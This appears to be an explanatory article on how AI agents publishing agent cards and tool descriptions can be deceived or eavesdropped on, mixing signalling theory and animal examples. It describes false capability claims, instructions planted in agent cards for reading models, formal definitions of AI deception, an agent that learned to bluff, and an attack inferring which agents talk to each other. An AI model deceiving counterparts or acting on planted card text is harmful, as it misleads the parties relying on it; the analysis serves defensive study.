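# Defences against deceptive signalling and eavesdropping among communicating AI agents

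## What do agents publish, and who reads it?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to carry out tasks for someone, and today it is usually built on a large language model. When asked for a travel plan, a chatbot writes one, whereas an agent checks the weather, buys the train tickets and books the hotel. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why agents now communicate. Agents increasingly specialise, so one trip may involve the traveller's own agent and those of a hotel company and a railway, and these agents have to find one another and exchange data.

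The two best-known agent protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google proposed in April 2025 so that one agent can hand work to another. Both depend on publication, because an agent can't use a tool or delegate a task until it learns that the tool or other agent exists and what it can do. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft, calls this step agent discovery. It can happen at start-up, when the agent reads a file at a known address, or during a task, when the agent queries a directory.

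Open publication helps strangers who want to work together, but it also helps competitors, who can read whatever customers can read, and cheats, who can fill in the same form as an honest firm.

### The freight board

One example is an open board where carriers' agents post spare truck capacity for other agents to book. A carrier with a half-empty truck has its agent post "12 pallets free, Friday". If the agent of a shipper (a firm with goods to move) books the space and the truck turns up, the carrier earns 10 units of money.

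A rival carrier can read the same post, learn that the truck has room to fill, and undercut it. A false carrier can post the same words without having a truck, for instance to collect a payment in advance, and gain 40, as much as from four honest bookings. It can do this only once, since the shipper will not book with it again.

The agent that publishes the post is the *sender*, and an agent that reads it and acts on it is a *receiver*. The post is a *signal*, something an agent emits or publishes to influence those who receive it. Agents also leave *cues*, pieces of information that their behaviour reveals without being meant to inform anyone. For example, if the carrier's agent logs in to check for bookings every few minutes on Thursday night, anyone who can watch the logins may guess that the truck is still empty, even though the agent hasn't posted that. A carrier has much less control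 over its cues than over what it posts.

A sender's *type* is the hidden property that receivers want to know. On the freight board, it is whether the carrier reliably turns up. The shipper's agent has to infer this from the post.

How far the receiver can trust the post depends on their *conflict of interest*, meaning how much the sender gains when the receiver believes or does something against its own interest. An honest carrier and a shipper both want the truck loaded on Friday, though they differ over the price. The false carrier wants a booking that the shipper would regret. The rival's conflict is with the honest carrier, and the rival can profit from it without lying.

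### Agent cards

An A2A agent publishes information about itself mainly in its agent card, a file in JSON, a text format of labelled fields that programs can parse. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the project froze version 1.0 of the protocol in March 2026. That version puts the card at a fixed path on the agent's domain. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the card, 8 of them required. The table lists these fields as they appear in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, next to the fields of an MCP tool definition.

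| Format | Main fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | name, description, version, supported interfaces (addresses and transports), capabilities, default input formats, default output formats, skills | provider, documentation link, icon, security schemes, security requirements, signatures |
| Skill entry inside a card | identifier, name, description, tags | example requests, input formats, output formats, security requirements |
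| MCP tool definition | name, description, input schema | title, icons, output schema, annotations |

A carrier's card might give the company's name, an address for requests, and a skill called "book pallet space", with the tags "freight" and "pallets" and the sample request "Book six pallets from Leeds to Bristol". A receiver can test some of the card's claims within seconds. For example, the capabilities field covers technical features such as streaming, which the receiver can check by trying to open a stream.

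Skills, by contrast, are free text, and another agent reads them when deciding where to send work. Ghumare says the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that a card can only list a skill or omit it. It has no field for how often the skill produces a correct result, the conditions under which performance drops, the evidence behind the claim, or a date after which somebody should check the claim again. Mittal also finds no trust signal in the cards, which slightly overstates the problem, since a provider may sign its card. A signature establishes who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but a correctly signed card can still contain false claims.

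A card can also be wrong and mislead the receiver without anyone intending to deceive. Language models judge their own competence poorly, as Mittal points out, and a provider may replace the model behind an agent without updating the card.

The card also lacks information that changes quickly, such as prices or free slots. A shipper's agent can learn from the carrier's card that the company books pallet space, but not that 12 places are free on Friday. A card can declare extensions to the protocol, so a group of firms could agree on further fields. An agent from outside the group would have to support the extension to use them.

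### Tool descriptions in MCP

An MCP server offers tools, such as a weather lookup or a database query, to any model that connects to it. In early September, *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) still described the 28 July 2026 version of MCP as the latest. In that version, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally lists the arguments the tool accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). These details are enough for a model to call the tool correctly, but, as with agent cards, they are not evidence that the tool does its job well.

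The optional annotations come closest to a statement about safety. They are hints about whether a tool only reads data, can destroy something, can safely be called again, or reaches outside systems. The specification requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That rule is sensible, but it means the hints carry little weight when a client doesn't already trust the server, which is when they would be most useful.

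In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying passwords. Only 195 completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 53 required credentials, and 150 failed.

The servers that ran advertised 2,766 tools, all with valid schemas, but 58.8% of the tools had no annotations. Annotation varied by server, with 72 servers annotating every tool and 122 annotating none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a lower annotation rate in a different sample, 325 of 1,856 tools, and finds security-relevant information in only 7% of tool descriptions.

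Publishers reliably complete the parts that software needs to make a call, but often skip the parts that would help a reader decide whether to make it. Afsar's figures on failed starts come from one attempt per server, so they don't distinguish dead servers from those with a temporary fault, and they cover only a type of server that makes up about 30% of the registry. Still, a registry listing is clearly weak evidence that the thing listed works, even when nobody is trying to deceive.

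The descriptions also change little. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reconstructed 120 observations of the same registry over 89 days and found that only 3.3% of servers had a different description after 30 days. The tools may be stable, or nobody may be maintaining the text. Bharti did not observe how the tools behaved.

The July release added a time limit to tool lists, which tells a client how long it may keep a copy before fetching the list again (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification's example the limit is five minutes. This provides only a little of the freshness that Mittal, writing in June, found missing, because it limits only how long a client keeps its copy. A client can fetch the list every five minutes and still receive the same outdated description each time.

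### Offers, status reports and ratings

Agents in a market also need to publish information that changes by the hour, and the standards vary a lot in how much they provide for this.

A2A defines a format for status reports. Each piece of delegated work is a task, which is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as submitted, working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The client can ask for the current state, keep a connection open for updates, or have updates sent to an address of its own. The format does not include independent confirmation. The agent that does the work also reports on it, so "completed" is a claim by an interested party, and the client has to inspect the result to verify it.

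A2A standardises cards, tasks, messages and the artifacts that tasks produce, but it has no specific format for offers or ratings. An offer such as "12 pallets free, Friday" would be sent as text or structured data inside a message. The board's operator has to define what a carrier commits to by saying "free", and until when.

The same goes for ratings. If shippers' agents are to report which carriers turned up, the board has to decide who may submit a report, about whom, and on what proof. A rating is also a signal, and its sender has a type and interests. For example, a carrier might well want to file a bad report about a competitor.

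### Why this data is cheap to collect, copy and act on

None of the problems above is new. Firms have always advertised, and rivals have always read the advertisements. Machine-readable data changes the cost.

Collection is easy because the data is stored in predictable places. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues surveyed agent cards with a program that requested the card path on 36.1 million internet domains. They found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains, though a search of this kind would miss cards inside company networks. The method would work just as well if many more cards were public.

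Afsar, an independent researcher, paged through the MCP registry and downloaded the details of every server in it. There were 24,135 on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 in mid-July. Publishers cannot easily prevent this because, as Ghumare notes, new clients cannot discover a card that is behind a login. On the freight board, a rival's agent could read every post every minute and compare them all, because every post uses the same fields.

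Cues can be just as easy to gather. Since the July release, MCP requests over the web carry the name of the requested tool in a header, so that gateways can direct traffic without reading the message body. Whoever runs a gateway can count how often a company's agents call a booking tool.

Copying is even easier. A false carrier can take an honest carrier's text and change the address, without having to design a convincing brochure or rent an office.

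The largest change is that programs now act on the data without human review. An orchestrator, an agent that splits up a job and delegates the parts, fetches a card, passes its text to a language model and decides whether to use the agent it describes. The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but does not require it. A purchasing manager would once have judged a false claim, but now a program does, and the same claim reaches every program that reads the card. The text can also contain instructions aimed at the model reading it, which is one reason the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, advises builders to treat a card as untrusted input.

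### Cheap talk, pooling and separating

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked directly. Cheap talk can still be useful. If two trucks are heading for the same loading bay and one truck's agent messages "I will take the left side", the other agent can believe it, because neither gains from a collision. Such messages are harder to trust when interests conflict, as they do between a shipper and a false carrier.

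Suppose that 8 in 10 carriers on the freight board are reliable and the rest are false. Posting is free, nobody checks the posts, and a booking is worth 10 to a reliable carrier and 40 to a false one. Both types will post "12 pallets free, Friday". Before reading a post, the shipper's agent puts the chance that a carrier is reliable at 0.8. After reading it, the chance is

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8,

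where each 1 is the probability that a carrier of that type posts. The post has told the agent nothing about type. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which all types send the same signal. It is stable for as long as 8 in 10 is good enough for shippers to keep booking, because no carrier of either type gains by staying silent.

Mittal argues that agent markets where callers accept advertised skills without checking them will settle into pooling, in which reliable and unreliable providers look the same, and then decline. Providers must spend money on computing and testing to be reliable, but those that do earn no more than those that don't. Reliable providers therefore cut back or leave, average reliability falls, and callers trust the whole market less. The argument follows George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, where buyers who cannot recognise a bad car will pay only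 the price of an average one.

Mittal's argument is theoretical, with no measurements behind it, and it looks too pessimistic as a forecast. It assumes that callers treat all providers alike, but a shipper's agent that remembers which providers failed to turn up last month already treats them differently.

In a *separating equilibrium*, different types send different signals, so receivers can tell them apart. If only reliable carriers posted, the 1 that multiplies 0.2 in the sum above would become 0, and the chance would rise from 0.8 to 1. This would last only if false carriers preferred not to post.

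Mittal states the condition as c > g, where g is the sender's expected gain from an overclaim and c is the total cost of keeping it up. On the freight board, g is 40. The board separates honest senders from dishonest ones if a false post costs more than 40 and an honest post costs less than the 10 that an honest booking brings in.

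## How does eavesdropping differ from deception?

Making a false post cost more than 40 would keep the false carrier off the freight board, but it would not stop the rival, who reads honest carriers' posts without posting anything.

The rival is *eavesdropping*, which means using a signal or cue to one's own advantage without being an intended receiver. The false carrier is engaged in *deceptive signalling*, which means publishing a signal that leads receivers to a false belief from which the sender gains. Eavesdropping requires an informative signal, because a post unrelated to where the trucks are is useless to a rival too. Deception depends instead on a receiver believing the signal, since the false carrier gains nothing unless a shipper acts on its post.

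| | Eavesdropping | Deceptive signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signal true? | Usually, or at least informative | No, or true but misleading |
| Who exploits it? | An unintended receiver | The sender |
| Who bears the harm? | The honest sender | Receivers first, then honest senders whom receivers stop trusting |
| What does the exploiter need? | Access to an informative signal or cue | A receiver who believes the signal and acts on it |
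| Which defences apply? | Publishing less, or to fewer readers | Costly signals, verification, reputation, comparison of sources |
| Freight board example | A rival reads a true post and undercuts the carrier | A false carrier collects a payment for a truck it doesn't have |

The shipper may even benefit from eavesdropping, since undercutting lowers the price it pays. An operator therefore can't count on shippers to report rivals who read the board, whereas a shipper who has lost a payment will probably complain.

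### Encryption and signatures on the freight board

Suppose the board encrypts every post so that only registered shippers can read it. This shuts out the rival, unless it registers as a shipper. But the false carrier can still post "12 pallets free, Friday", and the board will encrypt that post like any other. The shipper's agent decrypts it, reads a well-formed offer and books a truck that doesn't exist.

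Now suppose the board leaves posts open but requires every carrier to sign them. The rival can read the post as easily as before, and the signature helps it a little by confirming that the half-empty truck belongs to its competitor. The false carrier can sign a false post, just as a provider can sign a false agent card.

### Bats that listen for frogs

Male túngara frogs in Central America call from ponds at night to attract females, and the fringe-lipped bat hunts them by these calls. Halfwerk, Dixon and colleagues, in *Risks of multimodal signaling*, describe the bat as an eavesdropping predator that uses the calls to detect, locate and assess its prey. The bat sends no signal, and the frog that is harmed is the one calling, even though its call is accurate: there is a male frog where the sound comes from.

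*Host Call Frequency Drives Attractiveness to an Eavesdropping Micropredator* (2026) defines eavesdropping this way, as the exploitation of signals by receivers they do not target. The definition leaves out cues, which is a serious gap. One such cue is the ripples that a male of the same frogs makes on the water when he calls. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *bats use water ripples to hunt frogs* (2014), he stops calling when he sees a bat overhead, but the ripples keep spreading for several seconds and the bat can detect them by echolocation. The carrier on the freight board has a similar problem if it deletes its post but its agent keeps logging in to check for bookings.

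A defence can also produce cues of its own. Blood-sucking midges also find the frogs by their calls, and a frog makes more ripples when it swats at them. *Ripple effects in a communication network* (2023) found that these ripples prompt rival males to call more elaborately.

### Fireflies that answer for another species

Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly, and a perched female of the same species flashes back after a fixed delay. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, eat *Photinus* males. Naturalists had long suspected that *Photuris* females lured the males with false answers, and *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (Lloyd, 1965) reported the first direct observations.

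Lloyd searched for *Photinus* females by walking around at night and imitating the males' flashes with a pocket flashlight. Five times, *Photuris* females answered him. He watched one of them in Florida for half an hour. The local *Photinus* males gave two short pulses about two seconds apart, and she replied about one second after the second pulse, as their own females do. She answered twelve passing males and attracted all of them at least partway. The twelfth landed a few centimetres from her, and after more flashes she caught him and began to eat him.

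The false signal here is the hunter's reply, which attracts the male, and so harms him, only because it normally comes from a willing mate. But the hunter must read his flashes before she can answer them, so she also exploits a true signal to send the false one. Some *Photuris* send no reply and track prey by its light, which is eavesdropping without deception. A false carrier that reads honest posts and then copies them similarly combines eavesdropping and deception.

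The lure usually fails. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, observed hunting *Photuris* females 92 times in a Mexican forest, and only 9 of those observations ended in a capture. The males often hovered within a metre for several minutes, exchanging flashes without coming closer, and dropped out of the way when a female approached. They fly more directly to females of their own species.

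Maquitico and colleagues think this caution explains part of the low success rate. That is plausible, though they did not test it by experiment, and they may have missed some females that hunted successfully early in the night. Caution also takes time. A male that hovers for minutes in front of a predator could have spent them courting, and a shipper's agent that checks every post for an hour will lose some genuine trucks to faster competitors.

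### When does a false belief count as deception?

Biologists call the firefly's behaviour deception without claiming that she has a plan. An earlier paper from the Mexican group, *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* (2022), describes deception by its effects: one species transmits misleading information, and another responds in a way that harms itself and benefits the deceiver. Such *functional* definitions refer to what a signal does, not to what goes on in the sender's mind. They are convenient for describing AI agents because people disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or intentions.

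Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give a mathematical version for games between agents. Roughly, a sender has an incentive to deceive a target about some fact if

1. the sender gains by influencing the target's decision, and would lose that influence if the target could see the fact directly;
2. the target decides differently from how it would if it saw the fact.

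This definition is broad. In one of their examples, a system rewarded only for accuracy reports a diamond's position in coordinates so precise that its human operator can't interpret them. The definition counts this as deception because the operator learns nothing, even though the system gains nothing from the confusion. In another, a system withholds an intelligence report that it has not read. By the same standard, a carrier that posts its free space in a format shippers can't parse might be a deceiver. Ward and colleagues see this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. A system that passes such a broad test gives more assurance, but the test groups together behaviour that calls for quite different responses.

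The following year they published a narrower definition that brings intention back in. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a philosophical account in which deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A *structural causal game* is a diagram of a game with arrows showing which events and decisions affect which others, and what each agent observes before it decides. The diagram lets an analyst ask what an agent would have done if it had known something more, or if its actions had had other effects. Ward and colleagues use such questions to define the mental terms through behaviour:

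- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement to be true and would have acted differently had it known the statement to be false.
- An agent *intends* an outcome if bringing about that outcome was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen differently had the outcome been certain anyway.

A sender S then deceives a target T about a statement φ if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
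2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Their main example is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. It either defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then decides whether to attack. The sender gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing.

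In one equilibrium, the sender always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak sender gets 2 if it defends but 1 if it retreats, because the target then attacks. The target also does best by holding back when it sees a defence. The chance that the sender is strong is still 0.9, so holding back earns the target 0.9 on average and attacking earns 0.1. This is a pooling equilibrium like the one on the freight board.

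A weak sender deceives the target about φ, the proposition that the sender is strong, because all three conditions for deception hold. The target believes φ in the sense defined above, because it holds back as it would if it knew φ to be true, and would attack if it knew φ to be false. The sender intends the target to hold back, because preventing an attack is its only reason to defend. If the target never attacked anyone, a weak sender would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2. The sender does not believe φ, because it defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on φ.

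The bluff raises the sender's average from 2.8 points under an honest policy to 2.9 and lowers the target's from 1 to 0.9. A sender trained on this game without any safeguard learned to bluff in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023).

The same test fits the false carrier. The shipper books as if it knew the truck existed, and would refuse if it knew it didn't. The false carrier posts to get that booking, but doesn't act as a truck's owner would, since it makes no plans to turn up on Friday.

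The definition has the awkward result that the shipper "believes" the post even if it knows that 2 carriers in 10 are false and has allowed for the losses. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degrees, and that an agent's behaviour may not reveal what it believes or intends. The definition is also laborious to apply. Sahbane and colleagues' program checks for deception by going through every possible state of a game, which they warn may become unworkable in larger games.

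The functional definition is enough for a shipper deciding whether to book, because the goods stay on the dock whether the carrier lied or made a mistake. Intention matters to the board's operator, who must decide afterwards whether to ask for a correction or expel the carrier.

### Lies, selective truths, honest errors and copied signals

A *lie* is a statement that the sender knows to be false, such as the false carrier's offer or a carrier's invented complaint about a competitor. In *MITRA*, a model of how agents gather and combine evidence about one another, Staab and Muller (2010) distinguish lies that raise the reputation of the sender or its friends from lies that lower a competitor's. Anyone who can check the statement against the facts can expose either kind.

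That check fails against a *selective truth*, where every statement is correct but the receiver still draws a false conclusion. Staab and Muller point out that a sender can do this by hiding information, giving only part of it or taking it out of context. For example, a carrier might post "12 pallets free, Friday" without adding that the truck will leave only if another customer books ten more. The 2023 definition can still count this as deception because it depends on what the receiver comes to believe, not on the wording. The practical defence is to ask for the missing information, for instance by including a required conditions field in every post.

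An *honest error* leaves the receiver with a false belief that the sender did not intend to cause. Ward and colleagues give two examples. A tennis umpire mistakenly believes that a ball was in and calls it in. A submarine reports the position of a minefield correctly, but noise garbles the message on the way. Neither is deception under their definition, because the umpire shares the false belief and the submarine did not intend the decision that the garbled message caused. A carrier's agent that reads an outdated schedule makes the same kind of error as the umpire. Expiry times and easy corrections will prevent or fix more of these errors than penalties will.

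Deception can also be disguised as honest error. Ward and colleagues distinguish an *honest* agent, which accurately reports what it believes, from a *truthful* one, which accurately reports the facts, and note that a system could deceive while remaining honest by manipulating its own beliefs. A company could similarly lie through an honest posting agent by deliberately connecting it to an old schedule.

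A *copied signal* reproduces a signal that honest senders use, so that receivers mistake the copier for one of them. The copied words may be harmless or even true, but they imply something false about who is sending them, as the *Photuris* female's reply does. Copying depends on there being honest senders whom receivers have learned to trust.

Maquitico and colleagues note that a mimic needs to reproduce only the parts of a signal that the receiver uses to judge it. If a shipper's agent looks only at the skill tags and description in an agent card, a false carrier has to copy only those. The receiver should therefore base its judgement on something a copier can't easily reproduce.

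### Why reliable signals attract eavesdroppers

Most defences against deception make public signals more reliable, which makes them more useful to everyone who can read them, including eavesdroppers. In a related result, Ward and colleagues (2022) prove that an extra observation can never lower an agent's expected payoff if the agent responds optimally and everyone else's behaviour stays the same. This applies to a rival as well as a shipper, because either can always ignore the observation and act as before.

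Suppose the rival spends 4 on preparing a cheaper offer to the customers of any carrier that posts spare space. If the carrier is genuine, the offer wins business worth 10. If the carrier is false, it has no customers to win. With a share q of genuine posts, the rival's expected gain per post is

10q − 4.

At the board's current q of 0.8, the rival gains 4 by eavesdropping. If the operator checks every carrier and removes the false ones, q rises to 1 and the gain rises to 6, so the check that protects shippers also makes eavesdropping 50% more profitable. If q were below 0.4, the rival would do better to ignore the posts, but a board with that many false carriers would be little use to shippers either.

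The frogs face a similar problem. A male can add short "chucks" to his basic call. Females prefer calls with chucks, but the bats prefer them too.

The proof assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same, but in practice senders adapt. Túngara frogs seldom add chucks to their calls unless they are in a large group, where each frog is at less risk. In experiments, robots competing for food evolved to reveal less about its location. A carrier that loses more to rivals than the 10 it earns from a booking will stop posting, however well the board verifies its posts.

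Deception also depends on reliable signals, but it makes them less reliable as it spreads. In the war game, the bluff works only while at least half of the senders who defend are strong. If fewer are strong, the target does better by attacking everyone, so a weak sender gains nothing by defending. Eavesdropping has no such built-in limit, because a rival can read every true post on the board without making them less true.

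## What can an eavesdropper gain from honest data?

A carrier with a half-empty truck has to decide whether to post the space at all, because part of what a rival gains by reading the post is the carrier's loss. Suppose the post brings in a booking worth 10, but a rival that reads it makes a cheaper offer to the carrier's regular customers and takes away business worth 15. That business earns the rival only 10, since it had to cut the price. If p is the chance that the rival reads the post, the carrier's expected gain from posting is

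10 − 15p.

The carrier gains on average only while p, the share of posts the rival reads, is below two thirds. On average, it gains 2.5 per post if the rival reads half of them and loses 2 per post if the rival reads 80%.

Several occasional readers can do as much harm as one regular reader. If five rivals each read a fifth of the posts at random, the chance that at least one reads a given post is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. That is just over the limit, even if the carrier can lose its customers only once.

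On a board where a program can fetch every post every minute, the carrier should assume that p is close to 1, and by this calculation it should never post. But the calculation assumes that every reader is a threat, when a rival that has read a post still has to decide whether acting on it is worth the effort.

### When is it worth listening?

Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, modelled this decision for animals that hear another species' alarm calls. Fleeing uses energy and interrupts feeding, so an eavesdropper benefits only if the calls coincide with danger often enough. If b is the benefit of escaping a predator and c the cost of fleeing for nothing, eavesdropping pays when

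b × P(call heard, predator present) > c × P(call heard, no predator present).

For the rival on the freight board, b is 6 and c is 4, so it breaks even when 4 in 10 posts are genuine, as in the previous section.

How good the calls are depends on the caller, which has to judge from uncertain evidence, such as a shape overhead, whether a predator is there. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of such judgements, treats the caller as setting a threshold and calling whenever the evidence is stronger than that. A low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses predators. Only better detection reduces both errors at once. The caller's best threshold is

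x = δ/2 + (1/δ) ln((1 − h)/h) − (1/δ) ln v,

where h is the chance that a predator is present, δ measures how far the evidence from a real predator stands out from background noise, and v is the caller's own ratio of b to c. The first two terms give the threshold with the fewest errors in total. The last term lowers it for a caller that would lose more from a missed predator than from a needless escape.

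The table applies the formula to 1,000 occasions with h = 0.2 and δ = 2. The last column gives an eavesdropper's total loss, assuming that it hears every call and that a missed predator is three times as bad for it as a false alarm.

| Caller | Threshold | Missed predators | False alarms | All errors | Cost to the eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad (v = 1) | 1.69 | 76 | 36 | 112 | 264 |
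| Missed predator three times as bad (v = 3) | 1.14 | 39 | 101 | 140 | 218 |

The second caller makes more mistakes but is more useful to this eavesdropper, because its mistakes are the kind the eavesdropper would rather put up with. Turner and colleagues conclude that eavesdropping is most useful when caller and eavesdropper face similar dangers with similar consequences, and that this similarity matters more than the caller's overall accuracy. Hornbills, for example, respond to monkeys' alarm calls about crowned eagles, which hunt both hornbills and monkeys, but ignore the same monkeys' calls about leopards, which rarely threaten the birds.

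A carrier should therefore worry most about the rivals that most resemble it. A firm with the same kind of truck on the same route can use the message "12 pallets free, Friday" directly, while a firm that hauls only frozen food can do little with it.

False alarms give the carrier some protection. If it posts space before its schedule is firm and later withdraws some of the posts, a rival that spends 4 on each offer will waste money on the withdrawn ones. But this protection depends on the rival's costs. If a language model can prepare the same offer for 0.1, the rival profits as long as more than 1 post in 100 is genuine.

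An eavesdropper also gains less if it can find things out for itself. Australian magpies respond more strongly to alarm calls when an experimenter's barrier blocks their view. Similarly, a rival whose office overlooks the carrier's yard would have little need of the board. Hearing more calls helps only if the calls are already worth acting on, so a rival gains nothing by collecting more posts from a board where hardly any are true.

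The model assumes that eavesdropping doesn't harm the caller. That is often realistic for alarm calls, but it is wrong for the freight board. The assumption also leaves out how a sender responds once being overheard harms it.

### Robots that stopped lighting up near food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this with simulated robots that competed for food. Groups of ten robots moved around a square arena, three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It earned a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light without penalty, and the others could see this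 light with their cameras.

A simple neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot, and 33 artificial genes set the strengths of those connections. The genes started random. In every generation the program ran 100 groups of 10 robots, selected the 200 best scorers out of 1,000, and recombined and mutated their genes to produce the next generation. It continued for 500 generations and repeated the whole process 20 times. No robot learned during its life, so any change in behaviour came from selection.

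In one version of the experiment, the robots had to flash at random half of the time. Within a few generations they became good at finding food and staying there, so their blue light was brightest near the food. The light had become a cue to the food's location, although no robot was using it to tell the others anything. From about the tenth generation, robots were drawn to it.

This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away. In the main version, where the genes also controlled the light, the robots evolved to flash less, especially near the food. They flashed half of the time at first, but by the end they flashed only about 13% of the time when feeding.

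Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light gave away by ranking the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to dimmest and recording how often the food lay in each. From these four shares they calculated the entropy H, a measure of uncertainty, and from that the information

I = (H_max − H) / H_max,

which is 0 if the light says nothing about where the food is and 1 if it always gives the direction away. Information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell steeply until about generation 46. Even at its peak the light was a weak clue, yet it attracted enough competitors to make hiding worthwhile.

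The light still carried some information throughout the remaining generations, though, because other robots paid less attention to it once it revealed little. A robot that flashed beside the food then attracted fewer competitors, so selection against flashing weakened until it only just balanced the new mutations that brought flashing back. The evidence for this explanation is decent but not overwhelming. Selection against flashing was stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the correlation was small and statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 runs.

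When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its original value halfway through the experiment, the robots flashed a third less near food. This supports the part of the explanation in which mutation keeps the habit alive. But the information about the food's location did not fall, because robots with fewer harmful mutations were also better at finding food. More of them gathered there, and the crowd revealed the location even though each robot flashed less.

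The robots also differed in how often they flashed near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never did, while 11.2% flashed for more than half of their time there. Selection allows such variation when a behaviour has little effect on success.

These robots had an easier choice than a carrier, because they gained nothing by being seen, while a carrier that goes silent loses bookings. The feedback could still work on the freight board, because posting becomes safe again if carriers post so little that rivals stop preparing offers. But it would be weaker there, because a rival whose program reads the board with almost no effort has little reason to stop.

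### What one sender's silence does to the others

Suppose ten carriers post spare space each day and the rival has time to go after two of them. If it picks at random, each carrier has a one in five chance of being picked, and posting is worthwhile. If seven carriers stop posting, the chance for each of the remaining three rises to two in three, the threshold at which posting is no longer worthwhile. A carrier that withholds protects itself but raises the risk for those that still post.

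Defending oneself can also help a neighbour. Male túngara frogs call less while swatting at midges, and a male nearby responds to the ripples by calling more. In *Ripple effects in a communication network*, the researchers played recordings of the swatting male's and the neighbour's calling to 24 females. The estimated chance that a female chose the neighbour was 0.83. When the alternative was a male calling normally, females had no clear preference for the neighbour (0.46). The swatting male therefore loses mates because he calls less, and his neighbour benefits without becoming more attractive than a male calling normally.

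The researchers also expected the neighbour's richer calls to draw more bats. The bats showed no clear preference, but five bats are too few to rule out a moderate one. When the swatting male's recording contained no chucks, the one bat they tested flew to the neighbour in 19 of 20 trials.

Concealment is a different defence from swatting, but a carrier that posts less while others post as usual faces the same immediate problem, because shippers will book with whoever is easiest to find. Whether its rivals also move on to the other carriers depends on how many they can pursue at once.

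### Working out who talks to whom

An eavesdropper may want to learn about the parties themselves. Biologists distinguish *interceptive* eavesdropping, which uses a signal to learn about the world, from *social* eavesdropping, which uses it to learn about the communicators. Siamese fighting fish watch others fight and adjust their own aggression to what they see. On the freight board, a rival might want to know which carriers a large shipper usually relies on, even though nobody posts that.

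*Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stud
ies whether an attacker can work out which agents in a group communicate with each other. It assumes that the attacker controls one agent, knows which other agents take part, and can record conversations among similar agents in its own system. The attacker uses those recordings to train a program to identify the sender of a message by its wording and subject matter. The attacker then runs the program on the messages that reach the controlled agent to find out which agents are in direct contact with it. To map the rest of the network, the attacker either gets those agents to pass on more of their conversations or uses a generative model to fill in the missing links.

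In tests with four open language models, the method was about 60% more accurate than earlier ones when the agents had defences in place. Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by mean reciprocal rank. For each agent, the attacker ranks all the others by how likely they are to be in contact with it, and a true contact scores 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The 60% is an improvement over other methods, not the share of links that the attacker found.

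The result shows that deleting agents' names from messages is not enough to hide who sent them. The test probably made senders easier to identify, because each agent had its own role and agents with different jobs tend to write differently. Agents from ten carriers would be harder to tell apart if they all ran on the same model with the same instructions.

Assuming that an attacker controls one agent is a strong assumption in a closed company system, but a much weaker one in an open group, where the attacker may be a participant. For some purposes, an eavesdropper doesn't need message content. For example, a gateway operator can count a firm's calls to a booking tool.

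### Recovering a picture from its code

Machines can also exchange the internal codes of a neural network instead of text or ordinary files. The sender's network compresses the data into numbers, and the receiver's network turns them back into something useful. These codes look meaningless to a person, but they are not necessarily private.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Eavesdroppers Reason*, using photographs of faces sent by radio. Such systems often transmit the numbers that encode each image without rounding them into bits, which makes standard encryption hard to apply. The eavesdropper is a former user that still has the encoding network but not the decoding one. It receives the signal over its own noisy connection and knows only in general terms how that connection distorts the signal.

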